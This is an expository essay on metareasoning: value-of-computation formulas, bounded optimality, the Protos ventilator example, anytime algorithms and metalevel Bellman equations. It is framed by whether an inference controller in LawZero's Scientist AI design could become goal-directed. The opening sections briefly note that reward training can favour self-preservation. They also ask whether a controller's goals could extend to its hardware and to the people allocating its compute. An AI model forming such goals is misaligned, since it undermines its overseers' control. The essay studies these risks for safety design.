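# Metareasoning in Bounded Inference and Whether It Creates Agency

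## Limited computation, prediction without goals, and the question

Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop. Any system that cannot work out an exact answer in the time available needs it. For example, a program might read a statement and return the probability that it is true. In *The Case for Scientist AI*, a short account of an AI design proposed by LawZero, the non-profit laboratory that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" gets a probability of 0.05. If the program could run for one more second before answering, it could use that time to consider old weather records, how often precipitation in a Montreal January falls as snow, or the warming trend. The probability might move to 0.08, or it might stay at 0.05, in which case the user would have waited longer for the same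 answer.

A programmer can decide in advance how much computation (steps, samples, or tokens of text) a program may use on one query. This amount is called the inference budget. Alternatively, the program can set the amount query by query. In that case, the part of the program that determines which computations run, and how many, is the controller. It may be a separate module or just a tendency spread through the weights of a trained network.

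In most software, a controller that decides what to compute is an engineering detail. It needs more care in a system whose safety depends on having no goals, because choosing computations to get a better answer looks much like pursuing a goal.

### Why the exact answer is out of reach

The ideal answer to the Montreal query comes from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution of belief after combining prior beliefs with evidence. Each theory's weight is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it assigned to the observed data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a prior that falls exponentially with the length of the theory. If each extra bit halves the prior, a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the weight and must fit the data better to catch up.

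The answer to a question is then the weighted average of all the theories' predictions. Suppose two theories fit the evidence equally well, but one gives a drug a 90 per cent chance of causing harm and the other gives it 10 per cent. The average is 50 per cent. A network trained in the ordinary way can settle on either theory, so it might output 10 per cent with no indication of uncertainty. Bengio and his co-authors count this protection against overconfidence as a main safety advantage of the Bayesian approach.

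The averaging is hard to compute. For example, the chance that the grass is wet, given rain, is easy to estimate, but the chance that it rained, given wet grass, requires a sum over everything else that could have wetted it, such as snow, sleet, a sprinkler, and every combination of these. With *n* yes-or-no statements there are 2ⁿ combinations, which at 300 statements exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. A short description of the world does not help either. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, yet nobody can compute perfect play from them.

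Monte Carlo averaging replaces the impossible sum with a random sample. Write *y* for the statement in question, *x* for the context, and *z* for a possible explanation. The program draws *K* explanations according to their probability and averages what each implies:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(y \mid x, z_k)$$

The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many draws. Eventually, the value of computation for another draw (the expected improvement in the answer minus the value of the resources used) becomes negative.

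An answer from such a procedure is uncertain partly because computation is limited. The prior and the data fix the exact posterior, so the statement "the posterior probability of rain is below 0.1" is already true or false, but a machine without time to compute the posterior can only assign that statement a probability. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, attribute this uncertainty to limited computation and leave its measurement to future work. An extra second of computation can reduce it, while reducing uncertainty about the weather itself requires more data.

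### Doing well on a real machine

Designers therefore need a performance standard that a real machine can meet. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* compares four such standards, including perfect and calculative rationality. A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility at every instant, as though thinking took no time. No such agent exists outside trivial environments. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it began deliberating. Such a chess program finds the correct move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

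Metalevel rationality seems closer to what the Montreal program needs. For each decision, the agent finds the best combination of computations to run and action to take. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a similar idea in 1971, which was to maximize expected utility while accounting for the resources used in deliberation. But finding the best computations is itself a computation, and Russell and Subramanian point out that it is often harder than the original problem. A program could therefore spend more time deciding whether to run a computation than the computation itself would take.

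Their own proposal, bounded optimality, moves the optimization from actions and computations to programs:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{\,l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here *M* is a particular machine, 𝓛ₘ is the set of programs that can run on it, **E** is the range of environments it may meet, and *V* is the expected utility of the outcome when program *l* runs on *M* in those environments. Some program always meets this standard, because it compares only programs that the machine can run. For example, at least one of the chess programs that fit into eight megabytes of memory has the best expected results under tournament conditions, even though nobody knows which one.

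The definition of bounded optimality places no conditions on how a program works internally. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as the designer's statement of the problem, external to the agent, and note that a program may contain a representation of it but need not. A bounded-optimal program can therefore use its time very well without containing any description of the purpose that time serves.

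A program with limited computation may not make any choice at run time. Suppose every second of deliberation costs the same amount, as when a taxi waits with the meter running, and the designer knows the average quality and running time of each available decision procedure. The best program is then provably a single procedure, the one with the highest quality minus time cost, and the designer can select it in advance. For example, suppose one procedure scores 0.70 and takes two seconds, and another scores 0.74 and takes five. At a cost of 0.01 per second, the slower one wins, 0.69 to 0.68. At 0.02, the faster one wins, 0.66 to 0.64.

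When the deadline is uncertain, running several procedures in sequence can be better than running only the best one. In another of their examples, three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within ten seconds. Running them in that order and acting on the best result finished so far has an expected value of 0.25. Running only the best procedure has an expected value of 0.21, because the deadline has a 70% chance of arriving before it finishes. The order of the procedures is still fixed in advance. A controller that decides at run time becomes useful when queries differ and the program can estimate, at least roughly, which ones will benefit from more computation.

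Deriving the best program by hand works for small problems like these. For larger ones, developers usually train a network, often by reinforcement learning. The network produces outputs, a scoring procedure returns rewards, and training adjusts the weights to increase the expected sum of future rewards, with distant rewards counting for less. A developer could train a compute controller this way by rewarding accuracy and penalizing each step. Bengio and colleagues (2025) treat reinforcement learning as one of two main sources of unintended goals, the other being imitation of human text. They argue that training for reward favours subgoals such as self-preservation because staying in operation helps with almost any objective.

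### The layout of Scientist AI

Scientist AI is Bengio's proposal for building a highly capable predictor without such goals. The 2026 paper gives its formal requirements and argues that it would be safe. The paper does not report a working system, and for some parts, including data preparation, it specifies what an algorithm must achieve but does not provide one.

Ordinary language models learn from text as people wrote it, including the writers' purposes and errors. Scientist AI would learn from contextualized data, in which every record is either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of an executed computation, or a proven statement. A communication act records that somebody said something, along with the source, venue and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ contains the claim that the Earth accelerates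 constantly upward, and the record would state only that the FAQ contains it. The claim itself would become a latent statement, whose truth the data do not record and the system has to estimate. Scientist AI is meant to treat text expressing goals as evidence to explain, whereas an ordinary language model would learn to continue it.

The Predictor is a neural network that takes a context *x* and a statement *y* and returns a probability, *Q*(*y* | *x*). It is trained to match the posterior given the contextualized dataset, and the training objective is minimized only when *Q* agrees with that posterior on every query. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries. Its training must also satisfy consequence-invariance, the requirement that training never favour a predictor because of the effects of its deployed answers.

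The Predictor can answer in a single pass, or it can work with a second trained model, the Explainer, which proposes a small set of latent statements relevant to the query. The Predictor estimates how likely these statements are to be true and how likely *y* is in each case. The system then takes a weighted average. For the Montreal query, the Explainer might propose "the temperature in Montreal stays below freezing on 1 January 2030". Suppose the Predictor gives this an 80 per cent chance of being true, and puts the chance of rain at 1 per cent if it is true and 30 per cent if it is false. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.068, somewhat higher than the single-pass estimate of 0.05.

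The formula for the average given earlier implies that the two figures would be equal for a perfectly consistent set of probabilities, whichever statements the Explainer picked. They differ because no finite network is perfectly consistent, so the choice of statements matters only because computation is limited. Bengio and colleagues therefore describe the Explainer as a way to compute more efficiently, not as a source of truth. The Explainer is useful in mathematics, for example, where a good proof sketch can justify far more confidence in a conjecture than a network's first guess.

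The Explainer therefore already selects what gets computed. It determines whether the program considers temperature before El Niño, or leaves El Niño out entirely. The 2026 paper firmly requires one thing of this selection, which is that when a query involves somebody's claim, the proposed statements must include the truth of that claim. The definition otherwise allows the Explainer to propose several sets of statements for the same query, and doesn't specify how many or when to stop.

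The last part, the Scaffold, is explicit code that calls the Predictor and any other tools and decides whether to release an answer. In LawZero's example, a user enters the statement that certain steps will yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor gives it a probability of 55 per cent. Before releasing that number, the Scaffold has the Predictor estimate how likely the release is to cause a harm on the designers' list, compared with releasing nothing. If the estimate is 30 per cent, the Scaffold returns a symbol meaning "no prediction" instead of the number.

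Every selection the Scaffold makes has to follow explicit, audited criteria. Bengio and colleagues concede that the complete system may still be agentic when the Predictor is not, for instance if the Scaffold also calls an untrusted agent. They want any agency to be where people can inspect it. A limit of fifty samples per query, written into the Scaffold, is easy to inspect, but a tendency the Explainer learned in training to spend more computation on some queries than others is much harder to inspect.

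### Agency as a matter of degree

Whether such a habit amounts to agency depends on what agency is. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, identifies three pillars of agency: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A kitchen scale can only display weights, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Intelligence covers learning, remembering and drawing inferences from what one knows.

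Goal-directedness is the pillar that needs the most care. They define a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess engine, for example, prefers winning to losing. Training on log likelihood scores a classifier by the probability it gave to the right label. They argue that such a classifier has no preference between outcomes, because its objective follows from the observations alone. The same classifier would have a preference if its objective gave one class double weight.

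Each pillar is a matter of degree, and a system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all of them. Scientist AI is designed to have high intelligence, few affordances and little goal-directedness. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues held that removing any one pillar eliminates agency, and they restricted two for redundancy. Fornasiere and colleagues claim only that removing one substantially reduces the risks. The weaker claim is safer to build on because a designer will seldom reduce a pillar to zero.

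A controller of inference is hard to classify under this scheme. It seems to have few affordances, since it can only choose which computation to run or stop. It might be very intelligent. A controller trained to be accurate while using little time and electricity does favour some results over others, but those results are states of the system's own beliefs, and the definition of goals concerns outcomes in the environment. However, time and electricity are also part of the environment, and a controller that can call a search engine has options beyond choosing its own next sample.

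Fornasiere and colleagues require strict neutrality only of the component that estimates probabilities. They accept that the component that generates hypotheses, which is the Explainer's role in the later paper, may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because the neutral estimator evaluates them. This works well against false statements but less obviously against a lopsided selection of true ones, which can affect a finite network's answer. Bengio and colleagues partly address this problem with a training objective that penalizes arguments whose stated probabilities fail to support their conclusion. The amount of protection depends on how closely training approaches its target.

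The first question is therefore whether a network that learns to allocate its own inference computation comes to contain a controller guided by a goal, or only a set of habits that use computation well. If there is a goal, the second question is what it could come to cover. It might cover only the accuracy of the current answer and the computation used to produce it, or it might extend to later queries, the hardware that provides extra computing time, and the people who decide how much time the network gets.

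## How the value of a further computation is calculated

Knowing what an ideal controller would calculate helps in judging whether a network contains a controller with a goal. In 1952, I. J. Good proposed taking the time and effort of deliberation into account when making decisions. He called this Type II rationality to distinguish it from Type I, which follows the axioms of decision theory however much thinking that takes. In 1968 he applied the idea to chess programs, weighing time on the clock against the benefit of a better move.

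Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, turned Good's idea into a quantity that a program can calculate while it runs. They called it the expected value of computation. In its simplest form, for a candidate computation *c*, it is

$$\text{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}[U(a_c)] - \mathbb{E}[U(a_0)] - \text{cost}(c)$$

Here *a*₀ is the action that looks best now, *a*꜀ is the action that will look best after computation *c* runs, and *U* is the utility of an action's outcome. The result of *c* is not available until it runs, so the program averages over the possible results.

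Suppose a chess program rates move A at a 60 per cent chance of winning and move B at 55 per cent. A deeper search of B would return either 75 or 35 per cent, with equal chances. The program switches to B if the result is 75 and plays A if it is 35. The expected chance of winning after the search is therefore 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.675, a gain of 0.075 over playing A immediately. If the time spent searching lowers the chance of winning by 0.02, the net value of the search is 0.055. If the search could only return 58 or 52 per cent, the program would play A in either case, so the gain would be zero and the net value would be −0.02.

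Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a general account of this calculation in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. As Liu (1999) explains in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of the book's third chapter, they assume that the program knows what each action leads to but not how good the result is, as when a chess program knows which board each move produces. Their ideal controller keeps running the computation with the highest value until every value is negative, then takes the action that looks best.

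The formula for the value of a computation compares the action chosen after it with the action chosen before it, using the estimates available afterwards. Suppose a program rates move A at a 60 per cent chance of winning, and a search then shows that A should be rated at 40 and move B at 45. Switching to B raises the chance of winning from 40 to 45 per cent, so the benefit of the search is 5 points. The program's estimate of its prospects has fallen by 15 points because the search corrected the rating of A, not because it harmed the position.

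Subtracting a separate cost is also a simplification. Horvitz and colleagues start from a single utility that depends on both the quality of the result and the resources used, and they split it into benefit and cost only where the two combine by addition. Russell and Wefald assume that the cost depends only on how long the computation takes. That is reasonable for timed chess, but in medicine the harm from a delay can also depend on the patient's condition.

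### Probabilities for a result that is already fixed

The chess example treated two search results as equally likely, although the position, the rules and the program's code determine what the search will return. As with the exact posterior for the Montreal query, the uncertainty comes only from limited computation. Horvitz and colleagues use φ for the probability a program would calculate if it had time to finish. If the program must act before it finishes, it should use the mean of its distribution over possible values of φ.

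Standard probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty because its axioms require a reasoner to assign probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what it already accepts. A reasoner that satisfied them would know φ from the start, and no computation would have any value for it. Good responded by allowing what he called dynamic probabilities, which can change through thinking, without new evidence.

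In 1967 Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of a reasoner who uses it properly, and raises it if the information might change the decision. The proof assumes a coherent reasoner, so the guarantee does not cover a program with inaccurate expectations about its own calculations. Such a program can make a worse decision after more computation, for example by giving too much weight to a shallow search.

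One easily applied requirement of coherence is that a program's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates it expects to have after a computation. If the program expects another second of work to raise its probability of rain in Montreal from 0.05 to 0.08, it should report 0.08 immediately. It can reasonably expect the estimate to change, but not to rise or fall on average.

Russell and Wefald, in Liu's summary, estimate the distribution over results mainly by collecting statistics on how similar computations turned out. Horvitz and colleagues measured how quickly their medical program's answers became more precise, and proposed using idle time to simulate further cases and record the program's performance on them. With either method, the designer has to decide which past computations count as similar. A type of search that rarely changes the chosen move may still change it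 in the present position, and an average over past positions will not show this.

### Protos and the decision to use a ventilator

Horvitz and colleagues applied the formula in Protos, a program for medical decisions under time pressure. In their example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care begins to have trouble breathing. She may have mild respiratory distress or respiratory failure. If doctors put her on a mechanical ventilator needlessly, she may face a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. If she is in respiratory failure and they wait, she may have a cardiac arrest.

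*Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* (Horvitz, 1990) describes the complete Protos system. It contains methods of probabilistic inference, a network of medical knowledge, and a metareasoner that decides how long to continue the inference before recommending an action. Protos computes upper and lower bounds on the probability of interest. It divides the inference into subproblems and first solves those expected to tighten the bounds most.

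The intensive-care network had 37 connected variables, and one way of dividing it produced 144 subproblems. Solving all of them, at about 12 seconds each, would take almost half an hour. But in a typical case the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds, so most of the narrowing could happen in the first two minutes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that needless ventilation reduces utility by 20 points and leaving respiratory failure untreated reduces it by 80. Ventilating and not ventilating are equally good when the probability of failure is 20/(20 + 80) = 0.2, so the program should recommend ventilation above 0.2. Suppose also that the current bounds on this probability are 0.1 and 0.5, with every value between them equally likely. The mean is 0.3, which is above 0.2, so the program currently favours ventilation.

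Finishing the whole calculation instantly would change the recommendation only if φ turned out to be below 0.2. There is a one in four chance of that, and the change would then save 5 points on average. The value of perfect computation is therefore 1.25 points, the most that further inference could be worth.

Another 36 seconds would shrink the gap from 0.4 to 0.2. Wherever the new bounds fell within the old ones, their midpoint would be between 0.2 and 0.4, so the program would not change its recommendation and the gain would be zero. After 72 seconds the gap would be 0.1, and the midpoint could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.45. If all positions are equally likely, there is a one in six chance that the midpoint falls below 0.2, in which case changing the recommendation would save 2.5 points on average. The expected gain is therefore about 0.42 points.

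In Horvitz and colleagues' model, delay harms the patient only if she is in respiratory failure. If such a patient loses one point for each minute of delay, the expected loss from 72 seconds is at most 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36 points. Computing for 72 seconds is therefore just worthwhile, even though the first 36 seconds alone bring no benefit. Horvitz and colleagues state that a program should stop when no length of further computation has a positive value. Under that rule, Protos would continue. But the procedure they outline for a running program checks only one increment of time at once. With 36-second increments, Protos would recommend ventilation immediately.

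In their tests on the intensive-care network, the probability often didn't need to be exact because, for the sample cases and utilities they tried, the program could cross the decision threshold well before finishing the calculation. They describe these results as preliminary, and the utilities were estimates, so the tests support the method more than any particular medical recommendation.

### When the action is a reported probability

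A predictor such as Scientist AI acts by reporting a number, rather than by choosing between ventilating a patient and waiting. Its utility can be a proper scoring rule, which is a score for probability forecasts whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true probability. The best report is therefore the program's current mean, *m*, before a computation and its new mean, *m*′, afterwards.

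Suppose the score is the squared error between the report and φ. The expected error of reporting *m* is the variance of the program's belief about φ. A computation reduces this variance, on average, by exactly the variance of the new mean:

$$\text{VOC}(c) = \text{Var}(\varphi) - \mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(\varphi \mid c)] - \text{cost}(c) = \mathbb{E}[(m' - m)^2] - \text{cost}(c)$$

For the Montreal query, if another second of computation will move the estimate from 0.05 to either 0.08 or 0.02 with equal probability, that second is worth 0.03² = 0.0009 before subtracting the penalty for computing. Scoring the report against the actual weather gives the same value, because further computation doesn't change the uncertainty about the weather itself.

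In choosing a chess move, further search has no benefit if it cannot change the move, whereas a predictor can adjust its estimate by any amount, so every computation that might shift the estimate has some benefit, however small. The predictor's only reason to stop is the time that further computation takes. Probability theory does not determine how much accuracy a second of computation is worth, so the designer has to decide.

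The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, gives a forecaster the logarithm of the probability that it assigned to what actually happened. With this score, the benefit of a computation is the expected information gain, meaning the average reduction in uncertainty about whether the statement is true:

$$\text{VOC}(c) = H(m) - \mathbb{E}[H(m')] - \text{cost}(c), \qquad H(m) = -m\ln m - (1-m)\ln(1-m)$$

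The choice of score affects which queries should get more computing time. Under squared error, a shift of 0.03 in either direction has the same value whether the estimate starts at 0.05 or 0.5. Under the log score, it is worth about 0.010 at 0.05 and only 0.0018 at 0.5. A controller using the log score would therefore give considerably more time to unlikely events. This could be useful for predicting rare disasters, where the difference between 2 and 8 per cent may matter more than the difference between 47 and 53 per cent.

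For example, suppose the program estimates φ by drawing random explanations, and the statement is either true or false in each one. Before sampling, the program assigns equal probability to every value of φ from 0 to 1. At each stage, its probabilities for φ follow a Beta distribution with two parameters, which both start at 1. Each "true" adds 1 to the first parameter, and each "false" adds 1 to the second. The sum of the parameters is *n*, and the current mean, *m*, is the first parameter divided by *n*.

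One more sample will move the mean to one of two values that are 1/(*n* + 1) apart, with probabilities *m* and 1 − *m*. The variance of the new mean, and so the expected cut in squared error, is

$$\frac{m(1-m)}{(n+1)^2}$$

At the start, *n* is 2 and *m* is 0.5, so the first sample is worth 0.25/9, or about 0.028. The value falls as the samples accumulate, and it falls faster when they agree:

| Samples taken | Value of the next sample if all agree | Value if they split as evenly as possible |
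|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0278 | 0.0278 |
| 1 | 0.0139 | 0.0139 |
| 2 | 0.0075 | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 0.0067 |
| 4 | 0.0028 | 0.0051 |
| 5 | 0.0019 | 0.0038 |
| 6 | | 0.0031 |
| 7 | | 0.0025 |
| 8 | | 0.0021 |
| 9 | | 0.0017 |

Suppose each sample reduces utility by 0.002, and a program takes another sample whenever the value of doing so exceeds that amount. The program will stop after five samples if they all agree, and after nine if they split as evenly as possible. It takes more samples in the second case because the split leaves φ less certain.

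Agreement among the samples affects the value of the next one much less under the log score than under squared error. After five samples, the next is worth 0.0068 under the log score if all five agreed and 0.0078 if they split three to two. Under squared error, it is worth 0.0019 and 0.0038. A controller using the log score would therefore take a more uniform number of samples across problems, even though both scores reward honest reporting equally well.

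### The one-step approximation

The rule in the sampling example calculates the value of each sample as if the program will report its answer immediately afterwards. Russell and Wefald call this the single-step assumption. They combine it with a meta-greedy approach, in which the program compares individual computations rather than sequences of them. Without these simplifications, the value of one computation would depend on every computation that might follow it.

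The approximation can work well in practice. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) used it in a program for the board game Othello that estimated the value of examining each possible continuation and examined the most valuable first. The program convincingly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips only branches that cannot affect the choice of move. Both programs used the same function to judge positions, but Russell and Wefald's examined significantly fewer of them. But Russell and Wefald also showed that the single-step assumption does not hold in general.

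In the sampling example, the one-step rule is exactly right. After five samples that agree, the rule gives a sixth a slightly negative net value. If the sixth disagreed, a seventh would be worth taking, with a value of 0.0023. But the chance of a disagreement is only one in seven, so even with that possibility included, the sixth sample's net value is about −0.00003. Accounting for later samples doesn't change any of the rule's other stopping points either.

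The rule fails when several computations together can change a decision but the first one alone cannot. *Learning to select computations* (2017) illustrates this with an emergency manager who must use slow, imperfect simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Failing to evacuate a city that is then hit is very harmful, so the manager might need two reassuring simulations, rather than one, to justify not evacuating.

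For example, suppose evacuating a city carries a loss of 3 units, and leaving people in a city that suffers major damage carries a loss of 10. Evacuating is then better when the probability of major damage exceeds 0.3. The manager starts with the same uniform belief as in the sampling example, so the probability is 0.5. One simulation that shows no major damage lowers it to one third, which is still above 0.3. A second lowers it to one quarter, and cancelling the evacuation then reduces the expected loss from 3 units to 2.5, a gain of 0.5.

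The chance that both simulations are reassuring is one third, so the plan of running two has an expected benefit of about 0.17. Each simulation run subtracts 0.05 from that benefit. The manager runs the second only if the first is reassuring, so the plan subtracts 0.075 on average and is clearly worth following. However, the one-step rule gives the first simulation a benefit of zero, which is less than the 0.05 it subtracts, so the manager evacuates without running any.

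The ventilator calculation has the same structure, since 36 seconds achieves nothing but 72 seconds achieves something. According to *Learning to select computations*, the one-step rule is optimal when each further computation improves the decision by less than the one before. When the gains start small and then grow, the rule stops deliberation too early. A controller can avoid this by planning several computations ahead, but the planning also uses computation.

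A predictor scored on squared error is less prone to this problem than the emergency manager, because even a small change in its estimate has some value, but it can still stop too early. For example, when a program checks a proof sketch step by step, its probability that the conjecture is true may barely change until the last check raises it from 0.6 to 0.99. Each earlier check therefore seems barely worth running.

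### Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

A program can stop early only if it already has a usable answer. In the late 1980s, Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for one that can stop at any moment and whose answer tends to improve with time. The sampler is an anytime algorithm because it always has a current mean to report. Horvitz calls a closely related property "flexibility". His examples include sorting algorithms, which usually run to the end but can provide a partly sorted file if stopped early.

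The value of a partial result depends on what the user wants from it. When sorting a file, one user may need every record to be near its final place, while another may need only the first ten records in exact order. Different sorting algorithms suit these users, even if the algorithms take equally long to finish. A controller therefore needs a measure of both how much partial results are worth and how quickly they improve.

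Some algorithms need to know their time limit before they start. Shlomo Zilberstein and Russell called these contract algorithms, as opposed to interruptible ones. A contract algorithm given ten seconds may have no answer after nine. A program can make it interruptible by running it repeatedly with limits of one second, two seconds, four seconds and so on, and keeping the last finished answer. If an interruption comes just before the eight-second run ends, the program has used almost 15 seconds and has only the answer from the four-second run. In general, the program needs at most about four times as long as the contract algorithm to guarantee an answer of a given quality.

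A performance profile gives the expected quality of an algorithm's answer as a function of its running time. Designers can obtain it by running the algorithm on many sample problems or, in simple cases, by mathematics. For the sampler with a uniform prior, the expected squared error after *k* samples is

$$\frac{1}{6(k+2)}$$

The error starts at 0.083 and falls to 0.042 after two samples, but halving it again takes four more. The profile gives a stopping rule, which is to continue while the expected improvement from the next unit of time exceeds the loss from the delay. Horvitz's sorting program plots this balance. The net value of the partly sorted file rises at first, then falls once the shrinking improvements are smaller than the steady loss from delay.

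Dean and Boddy used performance profiles for deliberation scheduling, which divides limited time among several problems. If every profile shows diminishing returns and all the answers are due together, the program can give each successive unit of time to the problem that will gain most from it. Suppose a program can draw 20 samples for two queries, and errors on the second matter four times as much. The best division gives 6 samples to the first query and 14 to the second. The second query gets less than four times as many samples because its returns diminish too.

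Dividing time between problems is harder when their deadlines differ. Once the first answer is due, any remaining time can only help the second. Dean and Boddy's method therefore works backwards from the last deadline. It assigns the final stretch of time to the problems whose deadlines have not yet passed, then moves to earlier stretches, where more problems are still open. Zilberstein extended the approach to programs made of several anytime parts, where the quality of one part's output affects how well the next can perform. The designer then needs a profile of each part that accounts for both its running time and the quality of its input.

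An average profile can also be enough to set an inference budget before any query arrives. If each sample adds a penalty of 0.002, the optimal fixed budget under the sampler's profile is seven samples. The expected squared error is then 0.0185 and the penalty is 0.014, for a total of 0.0325. The one-step rule, which uses the results so far to determine when to stop and takes five to nine samples, has an expected total of 0.0321.

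Deciding at run time therefore saves only about one per cent in this example. The queries are fairly similar in difficulty, and the results of the first five samples do not change the value of a sixth by much. The saving would be larger if some queries needed a single sample, others needed hundreds, and early results helped to tell them apart. Zilberstein and Eric Hansen developed monitoring methods for such cases, which use profiles to predict future quality from the quality reached so far. These methods can also account for the time spent checking progress, so the program decides when to check its results as well as when to stop.

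## Choosing computations as a sequential decision problem

The one-step rule tends to stop too early. To avoid this, a controller has to value each computation by everything that might follow it. The metalevel decision process formalizes this task as a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice, in which each action moves an agent to a new state and brings a reward. In the metalevel process, the states are beliefs and the actions are computations.

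### The process and its Bellman equation

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, define the process by these parts:

- A belief state *b* contains the program's probabilities for the unknown quantities θ, given the results of every computation so far.
- The available actions are the computations that the program could run next, plus stopping.
- Running a computation *c* leads to a new belief state *b*′. The transition probability *T*(*b*, *c*, *b*′) is the probability, under *b*, of the result that leads to *b*′.
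- Each computation brings a negative reward, −cost(*c*).
- Stopping brings a terminal reward *R*(*b*), the expected utility of the best action under the final belief.

According to Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, a procedure fits this kind of model when its internal steps affect the evaluation only through the final output and the accumulated penalty for computing. A program answering the Montreal query fits if its computing affects nothing else, but a drone that plans while the wind pushes it off course does not. Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, cover such cases by tracking the state of the world alongside the state of the computation.

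Let *V*(*b*) be the highest expected total reward obtainable from belief *b* onwards. The Bellman equation defines it by comparing stopping now with the best way of continuing:

$$V(b) = \max\Big\{R(b),\; \max_c \Big[-\text{cost}(c) + \sum_{b'} T(b,c,b')\,V(b')\Big]\Big\}, \qquad R(b) = \max_a \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b}[U(a,\theta)]$$

The one-step rule makes the same comparison with *R*(*b*′) in place of *V*(*b*′).

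In the sampling example, the belief state is the two parameters of the Beta distribution, and the terminal reward is minus the expected squared error. Suppose the program may draw at most two samples, each of which reduces the reward by 0.002. The calculation works backwards from the second sample. After two samples, the reward for stopping is −0.0375 if they match and −0.05 if they differ, and they match with probability two thirds. From a belief based on one sample, drawing another is worth −0.002 − 0.0417 = −0.0437. Stopping there would give −0.0556, so the program should continue, and *V* for that belief is −0.0437. At the start, sampling is worth −0.002 − 0.0437 = −0.0457, compared with −0.0833 for stopping. The program should therefore draw both samples, and the one-step rule gives the same result.

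The two rules lead to different decisions if the program must answer "true" or "false" instead of reporting a probability. *Learning to select computations* uses this version, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose each sample reduces the reward by 0.02 and the first comes out "true". The probability of "true" is now 2/3, so the expected reward for stopping is 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.333. A second "true" would raise it to 0.5, and a "false" would lower it to 0. The average is still 0.333, which doesn't make up for the 0.02 reduction, so the one-step rule stops.

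A second Bellman step changes the decision. If the second sample is "false", the program can break the tie with a third and then answer. The third sample makes one answer 60 per cent likely, so the tied belief is worth 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.02 = 0.18 instead of 0. After one "true", continuing on this plan is worth

$$-0.02 + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.18) = 0.373$$

The second sample always has some value for a reported probability, but for a true-or-false answer it has value only if a third might follow. The terminal reward therefore determines which computations are worth running. Tuisov proves that when the final output is a choice between options, picking the most informative computation can yield an arbitrarily small fraction of the best available value.

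### Simulations and bandit problems

Many game-playing programs used a different theory, that of multi-armed bandits, to choose their computations. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payout rates and keeps every payout. Monte Carlo tree search simulates random continuations of a game and builds a tree of the moves tried. UCT, a version that Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in 2006, treats each choice of what to simulate as a bandit problem.

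Hay and colleagues argue that the bandit model does not suit the problem of choosing which move to simulate. A gambler loses money by playing a poor machine, but simulating a poor move usually takes no longer than simulating a good one. Suppose move A has an estimated 60 per cent chance of winning after thousands of simulations, and move B has an estimated 55 per cent chance after a handful. More simulations of A will hardly affect the choice between them, but a few more of B might. A bandit rule still gives many simulations to A because it treats simulated wins as if they were real. It also doesn't determine when to stop simulating, because bandit theory assumes an endless series of pulls.

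Statisticians had already studied a closer match, the selection problem, in which an experimenter pays for evidence about several options and then receives only the one they choose. Hay and colleagues built their theory on a Bayesian version of this problem.

### When the best policy stops

Their most general result is that, under the best policy, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. For example, suppose a program must choose between a familiar move that wins half the time and an unfamiliar one whose win rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Knowing in advance whether the unfamiliar move would win is worth a quarter of a win, because half the time knowing this would raise the chance of winning from 0.5 to 1. If each simulation costs a hundredth of a win, the best policy runs at most 25 simulations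 on average.

In this example the best policy also never runs more than 22 simulations. After 22 or more simulations, one more can never shift the estimate enough to justify running it, whatever the earlier results were, so the one-step rule would stop in every belief state that the program could still reach. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy stops too under this condition. They also prove that the best policy continues whenever the one-step rule does, so the one-step rule can stop too early but never too late.

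In some problems, there is no upper limit on how many simulations may be worth running. Suppose the unfamiliar move wins either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability, and each simulation reduces utility by 0.006. Solving the Bellman equation shows that the program should continue as long as simulated wins and losses differ by at most one. From a tie, two more simulations produce another tie with probability 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9. (Hay and colleagues give this probability as one third, apparently by mistake.) A tie restores the program's initial belief, so if simulating was worthwhile at the start, it is worthwhile again.

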